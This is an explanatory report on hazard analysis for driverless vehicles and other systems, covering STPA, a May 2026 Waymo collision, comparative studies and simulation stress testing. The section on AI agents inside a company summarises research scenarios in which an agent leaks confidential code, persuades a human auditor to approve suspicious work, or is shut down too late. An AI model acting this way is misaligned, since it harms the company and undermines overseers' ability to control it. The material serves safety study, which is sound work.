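| Not given | The software does not hold the taxi when the officer signals its lane to stop | H-1, H-2 |
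| Given | The software holds the taxi when the officer is waving it out of an ambulance's path | H-3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts the hold after the front of the taxi has entered the path of crossing traffic | H-1, H-2 |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The software ends the hold while the officer is still stopping its lane | H-1, H-2 |

Duration matters only for continuous commands like this one, because a one-off command such as "switch on the hazard lights" has no duration.

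Each entry needs a context, because the same command can be essential in one situation and dangerous in another. In the handbook's main example, an automatic brake has to slow an aircraft after landing but must not operate during a normal takeoff. The context also has to describe the real situation, without explaining why the command was given. An entry such as "The software ends the hold because it has lost track of the officer" includes a cause, which belongs in the next step.

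Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. That seems plausible for commands, since a controller either gives one or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim does not cover the contexts that make a command unsafe. Analysts still have to supply those, and they will include "while the officer is still stopping its lane" only if they have thought of officers.

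### Step four: loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could arise. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons. The controller may physically fail, follow a flawed decision procedure, have a wrong process model, or receive an unsafe order from another controller. Analysts must also consider safe commands that have no effect, such as a hold command that fails because the brakes lose pressure.

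Take the hold that ends too soon. Moving off would make sense if nobody were stopping the lane, so the analyst asks how the process model could come to contain that when an officer plainly is. The handbook suggests looking for false feedback, correct feedback that the controller misreads or ignores, feedback that arrives late or not at all, and feedback that the design never provided. For the taxi, these prompts might lead to several scenarios:

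- The officer beckons the next lane, and the software takes the gesture as meant for the taxi.
- The officer turns round, and the software no longer recognises the person in the road as someone directing traffic.
- A lorry passes between the taxi and the officer, and the cameras can't see the officer at all.

In the lorry scenario, the taxi stops on the officer's signal. A lorry crossing the intersection then hides the officer. The software treats the lane as stopped only while it can detect an officer stopping it, so after a moment the order drops out of its process model. The traffic lights are dead and no officer is visible, so the software applies the ordinary rules for an intersection without lights. It detects nothing in the taxi's path and ends the hold. The taxi moves off, and a car that the officer has waved through comes out from behind the lorry and hits the taxi.

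No component has broken. The handbook describes a similar mistake in the aircraft brake, where wheel speed may briefly read zero while the anti-skid function is working. The brake controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. In both cases, a momentary reading changes the system's record of a condition that has not changed.

The obvious remedy is a new constraint that once an officer has stopped the taxi, the software must hold it there until the officer releases it, whether or not the officer is visible. Testers can check this directly by hiding an officer from the cameras for two, ten and then thirty seconds. But if the lights come back on and the officer drives away without waving the taxi through, the taxi will wait indefinitely and block the road, which is H-3.

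The team therefore has to decide what else can end the order. The software might release the taxi once the lights have worked for a full cycle and other drivers are obeying them, or it might ask a remote operator. The operator is a new controller who needs feedback and may get it from the same blocked cameras. The team then repeats the analysis, as Leveson and Thomas expect.

### The collision of May 2026

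Something very like the lorry scenario happened to a robotaxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. The most detailed description is second-hand, from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car enthusiasts' website AutoSpies, which summarises Waymo's recall filing (number 26E087) to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled the taxi to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

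*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives Waymo's shorter version, in which the taxi followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, along with a separate one about closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles and interprets each recall as covering all of them.

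This kind of recall is done through a software update, so no one has to return a car. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September, about four months after the crash. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson calls both recalls voluntary and "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety.

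The website AutoSpies infers that the car apparently forgot the officer's order, but the reported events also fit other explanations. The software may have kept the order but treated a clear intersection as permission to go. Or it may never have stored an order, and stopped only because a person with a raised hand was standing ahead. Engineers would need to fix each of these problems differently. For example, a longer memory would not help software that wrongly treats a clear intersection as the end of an order.

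The match between the scenario and the crash does not show that a team using STPA would have written the scenario down beforehand. Anyone who derives it now knows how the crash happened, and that knowledge guides every choice, from drawing the officer at all to following up the lorry rather than the gesture to the next lane. A fair test would need an analysis dated before the crash, or analysts who had not heard about it. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which the analysts did not know about an accident, and they say that only STPA found its cause.

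An earlier recall provides better evidence that someone could have anticipated this one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo vehicles that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo submitted the report five months before the collision. In STPA terms, it also describes a hold that ended too soon, and an analyst could then have asked who else can order a taxi to wait. This is still an argument from hindsight, but it relies on a document that existed at the time.

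Waymo's analysts may also have listed the scenario and believed that the software could handle it. In that case, they would have misjudged a known hazard, and the failure would not be novel.

### AI agents inside a company

STPA needs only controllers, commands and feedback, so researchers have also applied it to companies that use AI agents. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI company's internal research agent, which was built on a large language model and had access to confidential code. He focused on the risk that the agent would leak the code. He took the set-up from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

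Mylius identified 14 entities, including the agent, its user, software that monitors it, a human auditor and the team responsible for the safeguards. He started with 18 hazards from a threat model and published four of them. He selected four of the unsafe control actions to represent a range of problems and worked out a loss scenario for each.

In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send code out but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the software around the agent orders a reset of its memory, a bug leaves the reset incomplete, and the design includes no check that it worked. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw of this kind, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command succeeded.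 In a third scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious.

Of these three, only the memory reset involves a defective component. An analysis of the model alone would probably not include the delayed shutdown, which results from a deadline and a weak security department.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but the evidence for this is limited. He compared his results with a safety case sketch that its authors never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same system by other means. He acknowledges that another systematic method might have produced similar results. He also took the 18 hazards as given, so the exercise shows much more about how well STPA explains known hazards than about how well it finds new ones.

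Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from real companies' public documents. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their control structure has three controllers (an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent), and the controlled process is the company's code.

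The unsafe control action they highlight is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. The order could be late because the oversight team sees the need to act but has to wait for a slow decision procedure, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. They also found a 30-minute monitoring delay in the published material, and they question whether that is short enough given how fast an agent acts.

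Both analyses therefore found that a shutdown could come too late. This is some evidence that STPA leads different analysts to the same problems, but Carlucci and colleagues did not work independently of Mylius. They cite his analysis and thank him for his comments. They also had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of their scenarios occurs in practice.

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. One of these, system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), is a way to find gaps in the written plan for a system. They applied it to published safety frameworks and found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. The frameworks did name someone who could expand a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have filled these roles without saying so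 publicly.

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) looks for harm that could build up from ordinary variation in people's work. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they reduce control. STPA handles this kind of drift less well, because there may be no single command to mark as unsafe. The handbook does tell analysts to consider whether a decision procedure has become inadequate over time, but an analyst who examines controllers one at a time could easily miss that control is weakening across all of them.

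### What the control structure leaves out

Mylius drew a control structure with 14 entities, while Carlucci and colleagues drew one with three controllers for much the same kind of system. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. In their view, STPA lets others inspect such judgements but does not remove the need for them.

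Some errors in drawing the control structure do little damage. Leveson and Thomas explain that an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will miss it in step three, but will usually find the same scenario in step four as a case of missing feedback. Omitting a controller is more serious. A team that draws the taxi, its remote operators and the traffic lights could easily leave out the police officer, because most intersections don't have one. The rest of the analysis would then cover traffic lights at length and omit hand signals, although every entry would still trace back to a hazard.

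A well-chosen hazard offers some protection. H-2 refers to other traffic having priority, which should prompt someone to ask who can grant it. Police officers, firefighters, road workers and school crossing guards can, and perhaps so can a passer-by waving cars around a crash. The passer-by has no legal authority, so a team could reasonably disagree about whether to include one, and STPA has no step for determining when the list is complete.

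The diagram also doesn't show the lorry. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure doesn't usually represent purely physical relationships, such as how close things are to each other. Analysts will consider the lorry only if they ask why the officer's signal might not reach the software and happen to think of a lorry as a cause.

Learned software also makes it much harder to confirm why the car moved. In conventional software, an engineer can look for the variable that stores the officer's order and find out what deletes it, but a monolithic model may have no such variable. The analyst can still write the constraint, and testers can still hide an officer from the car.

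### Too many scenarios, and no probabilities

A full analysis can also produce more scenarios than a team can deal with. In an invented example, the driving software has 15 control actions and the team considers six contexts for each of the four types, which makes 360 unsafe control actions. With five loss scenarios each, the team has 1,800 to review before it analyses the remote operators or the maintenance staff.

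Leveson and Thomas note that each result traces back to one or more losses, so a team can rank the results by how serious those losses are. This helps when a product has very different kinds of loss, but less so with a taxi, because a large share of the scenarios lead to possible death or injury.

STPA deliberately does not rank scenarios by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method. A team records an unsafe control action even if the design already includes a safeguard against it, because the safeguard might not work. This avoids FMEA's problem with failures that a team finds hard to imagine, but it also means STPA provides no estimate of residual risk. A team with 1,800 scenarios and one month will rank them somehow, and without a scale from the method, it may never record its reasons.

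Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They leave the ranking to people with access to a company's incident history. Mylius suggests choosing the most important loss before step three and following up only the commands that could lead to it. This saves a lot of work, but the team doesn't examine the rest of the system and could miss a novel failure mode there.

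Language models can help with the volume of work in STPA. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a model propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and a separate instance sort them into groups. They warn that this approach can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

STPA does not have to take much labour. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was again made in hindsight, and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote the report on the pilot.

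### Fleets and suppliers

The intersection example has one taxi and one officer. A fleet also has dispatch software, remote operators who each watch several cars, and identical driving software in every vehicle. An analyst can add the dispatch software and the operators to the diagram as controllers, but the taxis' effects on one another are harder to include. Twenty taxis waiting near a closed road form 190 pairs, and the group changes every few minutes. One operator may easily handle a single taxi that has lost sight of an officer, but not twenty that send requests for help at once.

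Taxis from several companies may also meet at the same intersection. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Each company would then treat its competitors' taxis as part of the environment, and no team would analyse how two companies' taxis might each wait for the other to go first. STPA can represent many vehicles when something has authority over them all, as air traffic control has over aircraft, but city streets often have no such authority.

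A similar gap can exist within a single car. Suppose a manufacturer buys perception software from one supplier and planning software from another. The perception software deletes a person from its output two seconds after losing sight of them. The planning software assumes that no officer is at an intersection if none is detected. Both rules are sensible, but together they produce the lorry scenario, and neither supplier's documents contain both rules.

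The manufacturer can reduce this problem by starting early. An analyst can carry out STPA on a rough control structure before anyone has written the software, so the manufacturer can put requirements in the contract, for example that the perception software must report a hidden officer as hidden instead of absent. Starting early is harder when the manufacturer buys finished products from suppliers who keep the internal design confidential. The analyst then has to ask each supplier the right question, such as how long the software keeps a record of a person it can no longer detect, and is unlikely to ask it unless they already suspect the problem.

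## How many hazards the analyses find

Nobody has a complete list of a robotaxi's hazards, so researchers can't calculate what percentage of them an analysis found. Instead, they compare lists from two methods or two teams, or compare a list with accident reports. Comparing two lists shows which hazards appear on only one of them, but researchers have to estimate how many are missing from both. Those missing hazards are the most likely to become novel failure modes.

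The boldest claim about how many hazards an analysis finds is in the STPA handbook, where Leveson and Thomas write that in many evaluations against fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Their only reference is a footnote to workshop presentations at their own university. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

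Sulaman and colleagues summarise the earlier comparisons that have been published. In a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified the causes in the official fault trees and others in software and system design. In a study of a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, it led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official documents. Leveson co-wrote both papers, and people usually apply their own method with more skill and patience than its rivals, though that doesn't make the papers wrong. Sulaman and colleagues also criticise the authorship of earlier comparisons, and this was one reason they did their own.

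### Two lists for one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues report that FMEA found 21 hazards in the forward collision avoidance system described earlier, and STPA found 22. Both methods found 13 of the 30 distinct hazards. STPA missed eight that FMEA, the older method, found, including the attacker who poses as a measurement device.

STPA led to one kind of event that is missing from the FMEA worksheet, needless automatic braking. The method requires the analyst to ask what happens if each command is given wrongly, which leads to this event almost at once. But the STPA list has three entries for needless braking, one for each point at which a false signal could arise. Another analyst might have written a single entry, so a difference of one between the STPA and FMEA totals is not meaningful.

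Neither list includes a hazard that the researchers classified as human error, and they suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the system warns the driver and waits for a response before it brakes. Both lists omit the hazard that a driver who has come to rely on the automatic brake may watch the road less.

A different person applied each method. Sulaman had done the STPA for an earlier paper, and Armin Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results. They spent roughly the same amount of time. Keeping the analysts apart prevented copying, but it also means that any difference between the lists could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The researchers conclude that the two methods found similar types of hazard and complemented each other, with STPA giving more detailed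 causes.

### Comparisons on other systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, more carefully separated the effect of the method from that of the person using it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision avoidance system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote down rather than the hazards.

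| Method | Mean "recall" | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total number found across all three. The three means add up to exactly 1, but they would add up to more if two methods had led to the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. Either the methods never led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, 0.443 is STPA's share of all the requirements the students wrote, and the experiment doesn't measure overlap.

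STPA also took longer, so its 36% lead over FMEA in hazards found falls to about 10% per minute of work. Fault trees were at a disadvantage because they cover only accidents named in advance. The result is weak evidence about experienced teams, since it rests on three group reports per method, all by near-beginners.

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods that cover attacks as well as accidents: an extended FMEA, an extended STPA and CHASSIS, which applies HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people use a system. The boat was a three-metre model that an operator still controlled remotely.

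With the extended FMEA, the team mostly identified failures of single components, such as a lost connection. With STPA, it found that a boat could set off while other ships were leaving and the dock had therefore not given permission. With CHASSIS, it found that an operator could start work before completing the safety procedures while delays made the boat carry out commands too late.

The researchers conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than the extended FMEA. They don't report how many hazards each method found, and they limited the FMEA to the boat's embedded computer, so it was unlikely to reveal hazards at the dock. They also applied the methods in sequence, starting with the FMEA, so if the same people did all three, they knew the boat better each time. Excluding work on countermeasures, the extended FMEA took 55 hours and STPA took 82, including 30 spent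 drawing the control structure. The researchers do not consider any of the three methods sufficient for a boat that learns.

Heikkilä and colleagues, at the Finnish research centre VTT, studied driverless machines that carry containers around a port on roads shared with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The two teams agreed on a description of the system, exchanged some ideas at the start and then worked separately for about the same length of time. They found mostly similar scenarios, many of which involved commands given late or in the wrong order. The researchers attributed the similar results to the similarity between HAZOP's guide words and STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

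The participants thought the methods differ most where a machine works as designed and still causes harm. HAZOP is a search for deviations, so it gives a team no reason to question the design. A HAZOP team may also fail to check whether a machine confirms that it has carried out a command. The participants based these judgements on experience and gave no counts, and only one of the three people using STPA had used it before.

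*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to automatic emergency braking and evaluates them with a model of why people accept and use a technology. That is a sensible way to find out which method engineers will adopt, but a popular method can still miss hazards. The paper also discusses combining the methods.

Together, these studies provide much stronger evidence for using more than one method than for choosing a single best one. None of them supports the claim that STPA takes less time. STPA took about as long as the alternative in two of the four studies that recorded time, and longer in the other two.

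### Estimating what both methods missed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, tagging them and letting them go. They then catch a second group and check what share of it is tagged. The same *capture-recapture* calculation can estimate the number of hazards if two analysts have listed them independently.

Suppose the first list has n₁ hazards, the second has n₂, and m are on both. The second analyst found m/n₁ of the first analyst's hazards. If that is also the share of all hazards that the second analyst found, then n₂ is m/n₁ of the unknown total N, and

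N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the collision avoidance study, STPA found 22 hazards, including 13 of the 21 (62%) that FMEA found. If STPA also found 62% of all the hazards, the total is about 35.5 (22 × 21 / 13). The two analyses together found 30 distinct hazards, so both would have missed about five.

This estimate is fragile, first because of how the researchers counted. In the table where Sulaman and colleagues match the two lists, 13 FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA entries. The formula is valid only if both lists count hazards in the same way. Merging the FMEA entries in each of those pairs gives lists of 19 and 22 with 11 in common, and an estimate of eight missed hazards.

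The matching itself also takes judgement. Sulaman made the first version, and Beer added one match when he reviewed it. Other pairs are debatable. The researchers record "radar and camera in error" as found only by FMEA, and wrong input from the object detection system, caused by a malfunctioning camera or radar, as found only by STPA. Many engineers would call those the same hazard. Changing a single match has a large effect:

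| How the lists are matched | In common | Distinct hazards found | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts, 21 and 22 | 13 | 30 | 35.5 | 5.5 |
| Paired FMEA entries merged, 19 and 22 | 11 | 30 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Merged, without the match added on review | 10 | 31 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| Merged, with the radar and camera entries also matched | 12 | 29 | 34.8 | 5.8 |

Chance adds more uncertainty. With lists this short, the estimate has a standard error of about five hazards even if every match is right.

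The calculation also assumes that finding a hazard with one method makes it neither more nor less likely that the other method finds it. This is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. In an invented example, two analysts use different methods on a system with 40 hazards. Each has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 easy hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each analyst lists 20 hazards, and 16.4 appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24.4. The analysts have found 23.6 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed 16.4, nearly all of them hard.

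The estimate will instead be too high if FMEA draws attention to components and STPA to commands, because the lists will then overlap less than two independent lists would. For the collision avoidance system, it isn't clear which effect is larger. Both analysts worked from the same patents and papers, so they would probably both miss any hazard that those documents gave no hint of, however different their methods.

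### Two contractors, one requirement

A British defence purchase provided a rare chance to compare professional teams. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes two contractors who competed to supply equipment for a vehicle. Each analysed its own design against the same user requirement and safety standard. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

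| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated share found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

At the midpoint, 34 of the 56 known hazards were on only one list. Some of the gaps were mundane. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. Caseley and colleagues advise against blaming the teams and take the gaps as a sign that even simple hazards are hard to identify.

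They read the later figures as a sign that the process had matured, and suggest that finding about 85% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result. But the number of distinct hazards fell by ten between the comparisons, so the better agreement did not come only from each team finding what it had missed. A different auditor also did the matching, and some matches were hard to make. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals.

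The final estimate implies that the two teams together missed less than one hazard. The invented example with 20 hard hazards gave almost the same estimate, although the true number missed was 16. Two teams with the same requirement, standard and techniques are likely to find the same hazards easy to identify. The formula also assumes that both teams searched the same set of hazards, but their designs differed, so some hazards could exist in only one design. The 85% is therefore best read as a share of only those hazards that this kind of team tends to find.

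The contractors did not always agree on how severe a shared hazard was. Of the 35 shared hazards, they gave 23 the same severity. They differed by one grade on seven and by two on three. On the remaining two, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Most of the discrepancies had a reasonable explanation, such as a design with more toxic materials. But a team that ranks its work by severity, as in FMEA, could put the same hazard near the top or the bottom of its list.

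### Whether repeated analyses agree

Separate teams working on the same system seldom produce the same list of hazards. Caseley and colleagues summarise experiments in which Suokas measured the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that any one team had identified. With HAZOP, this share reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell to as low as 50% when he included the events leading up to an accident and the permanent conditions that made it possible. The lower figure is more worrying for a designer, because a safeguard usually has to act on a cause. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

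Torkildson and colleagues expect FMEA and STPA to give more repeatable results than CHASSIS, which relies more on expert judgement. That is plausible, but they did not have a second team repeat any of the analyses. Repeatability is also a limited goal, because two teams that fill in the same template will agree more, but may do so because neither looks for hazards the template doesn't cover.

Suokas also checked the analyses against accident reports and found that HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards the reports described. This is better evidence about missed hazards than any overlap between analysts' lists. Accident reports are incomplete too, since a system may reach the end of its life without an accident that reveals a particular hazard. A new kind of vehicle has no accident reports when its designers need to know what their analysis has missed.

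The chemical industry has been concerned about the completeness of hazard analyses for decades. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that an analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has covered and which nobody has investigated. He examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. In a related project, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, repeated their analysis at several stages of the unit's design and construction. Repeating the analysis makes sense because some hazards arise only when someone chooses a particular valve or installs it backwards.

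A team can achieve completeness in Taylor's sense by listing the types of hazard it looked for and showing that it looked for each of them in every part of the system. With such a table for the braking system, Sulaman and Beer could have seen from an empty "driver behaviour" row where to look next. The table would not have helped them find a type of hazard that no one had thought to include.

Later work has not removed this limit. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say that HAZOP and FMEA don't guarantee completeness and that attempts to automate part of HAZOP have not been fully satisfactory. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) reports that a "check the box" mentality persists even though investigations of industrial incidents show that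 review meetings fail to recognise some hazards.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a hazard list in minutes, and one test of the model is to compare its list with one written by experts. Suppose the experts list 40 hazards and the model lists 60, of which 30 match. The model has found 75% of the experts' hazards, which is useful to know if the aim is to save the experts' time.

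The other 30 entries are harder to score. A test that treats the expert list as correct will count them all as errors, and it would give 100% to a model that only reproduced that list. Some of the 30 may be errors, such as a failure of a sensor that the vehicle doesn't have. Others may be real hazards that the experts missed, and finding those would be the best reason to use a model. Somebody has to check each entry against the design, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Even then, the test won't detect hazards missing from both lists.

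Capture-recapture would not solve this problem. Language models learn from published text, including accident reports and worked hazard analyses, so they tend to find the hazards that experts already write about. A model's list will then overlap heavily with the experts' list, and the estimate of missed hazards will be too low. Running the same model twice is worse, because both runs have the same gaps in knowledge.

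A better test would use hazards that came to light after the analysis. Researchers could give a model the design documents of an older system and check its list of hazards against later accidents and recalls, as Suokas did with HAZOP. To rule out hindsight, they would have to use accidents that were not in the model's training data. They would also need to count the false entries, because a team could easily overlook the one hazard that matters in a very long list.

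## Searching for failures in simulation and replayed data

The hazard lists compared so far contain only hazards that an analyst or a language model came up with. A computer can find other failures by running the system through thousands of simulated situations and looking for those that end badly. Engineers still decide what can vary in the simulation and what counts as a bad outcome, but they don't have to think of the combination of conditions that causes it.

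### Turning a situation into numbers

Suppose a car cuts in front of a driverless taxi on a motorway. In *scenario-based testing*, engineers describe this with a few parameters, such as the gap the car leaves (5 to 50 metres), how much slower it is than the taxi (0 to 15 m/s), how long it takes to change lanes (1 to 6 seconds) and how wet the road is. Each set of values defines one simulated run. The simulator moves the other car, passes its position to the taxi's software and moves the taxi as the software commands.

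After each run, a program calculates a score, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles. This is more useful than recording only whether they collided, because runs with minimum distances of 0.4 and 12 metres both end without a collision, but the first is a much better place to continue the search. The program shortens the gap a little or makes the road wetter, runs the scenario again and keeps any change that reduces the minimum distance.

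There are too many combinations to try them all, particularly when behaviour can change during a run. If the other driver can choose among ten manoeuvres every second for 30 seconds, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences.

### The curse of rarity

The simplest alternative is *Monte Carlo* simulation, in which a program draws situations at random, with the same frequency as in real traffic. Most of these runs are uneventful because crashes are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully would produce about one crash every 530,000 miles.

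Liu and Feng describe a *curse of rarity*: when an event is rare enough, most available data contain little information about it, so the amount of data needed grows dramatically. They distinguish this from the older *curse of dimensionality*, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning handles many variables well if it has plenty of relevant examples, while statistical methods for rare events need fewer examples but work best with few variables. Driving involves many variables and offers few relevant examples, so both approaches are difficult to apply.

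### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any vehicle will crash if its surroundings are hostile enough, because an oncoming car can always swerve into its path at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the *most likely* path to a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

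In adaptive stress testing, a second program controls the disturbances, which can be anything random in the simulation, such as wind or other people's behaviour. For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. The program uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise a total reward made up of:

- log p(x) at each step, where p(x) is the probability of the chosen disturbance
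- a fixed reward of zero or more if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other

The probabilities of successive disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose one path to a collision needs three events, each with a probability of one in ten, and another needs a single event with a probability of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the first path scores −3 and the second −4, so the program ranks the first path higher.

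Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one encounter, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the climb started from below the other aircraft.

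The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some encounters each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction and came closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem, so it was not a novel failure mode, but the result shows that the search can find a real design flaw without being given a description of it.

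Many of the other near-collisions required pilots to fly in ways the researchers considered extremely rare. Some were even less likely than modeled, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that would have alerted the pilots. "Most likely" therefore means most likely under the simulator's probabilities.

The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters that ended in a near-collision under ACAS X but not under the older system it was due to replace. They found 28 among 27,000 paths. When they searched for near-collisions that occurred only under the older system, they found 39. ACAS X was safer overall, but it had some failures that the older system did not, and a comparison of average safety would not reveal them.

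*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and recommended more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, describe their test as the first on a commercial driving system. In the test, a vehicle cuts in front of a driverless truck, and the search program adds errors to the vehicle position that the truck's software receives. The researchers compared random sampling and adaptive stress testing with *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which trains a generative model on the error patterns that bring the vehicles closest together, draws new patterns from it and repeats.

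| Method | Simulated runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The percentages show how often each method produced errors that caused a crash, not the truck's crash rate. A high figure can come from causing much the same crash repeatedly, as adaptive stress testing tended to do. Although adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, diffusion-based sampling found collisions that were more likely, as well as more varied. The balance of the rewards may partly explain this. When Warner and colleagues reduced the penalty for ending a run without a collision, the program caused fewer but more likely collisions.

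The results also depended heavily on the search program's own settings. With the middle two of the four learning rates tested, 96% of training runs ended in a collision, but with the highest and lowest, 3% did. A team that chose the highest or lowest rate could have judged the same truck to be much safer. Lee and colleagues make the related point that when a search finds nothing, the failure may be unreachable or the program may have missed it.

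Someone also has to decide which discovered crashes matter. Braking could not have prevented four of the nine collisions found with diffusion-based sampling, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the truck's planning software. They then grouped the crashes found with adaptive stress testing into three patterns of sensor error. Errors in the other vehicle's distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors, which gives engineers something more specific to fix than hundreds of separate crashes.

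Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, uses a similar search. Smith reports in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that the search found a previously unknown failure in which the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that the search took minutes to find a situation that would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of driving. Finding the failure before release is valuable, but a fleet of 50 trucks could drive that far in a few days. The example is therefore weak evidence that the tool can find failures that are rare for a whole fleet, and it comes from the company's own undated account of its tool.

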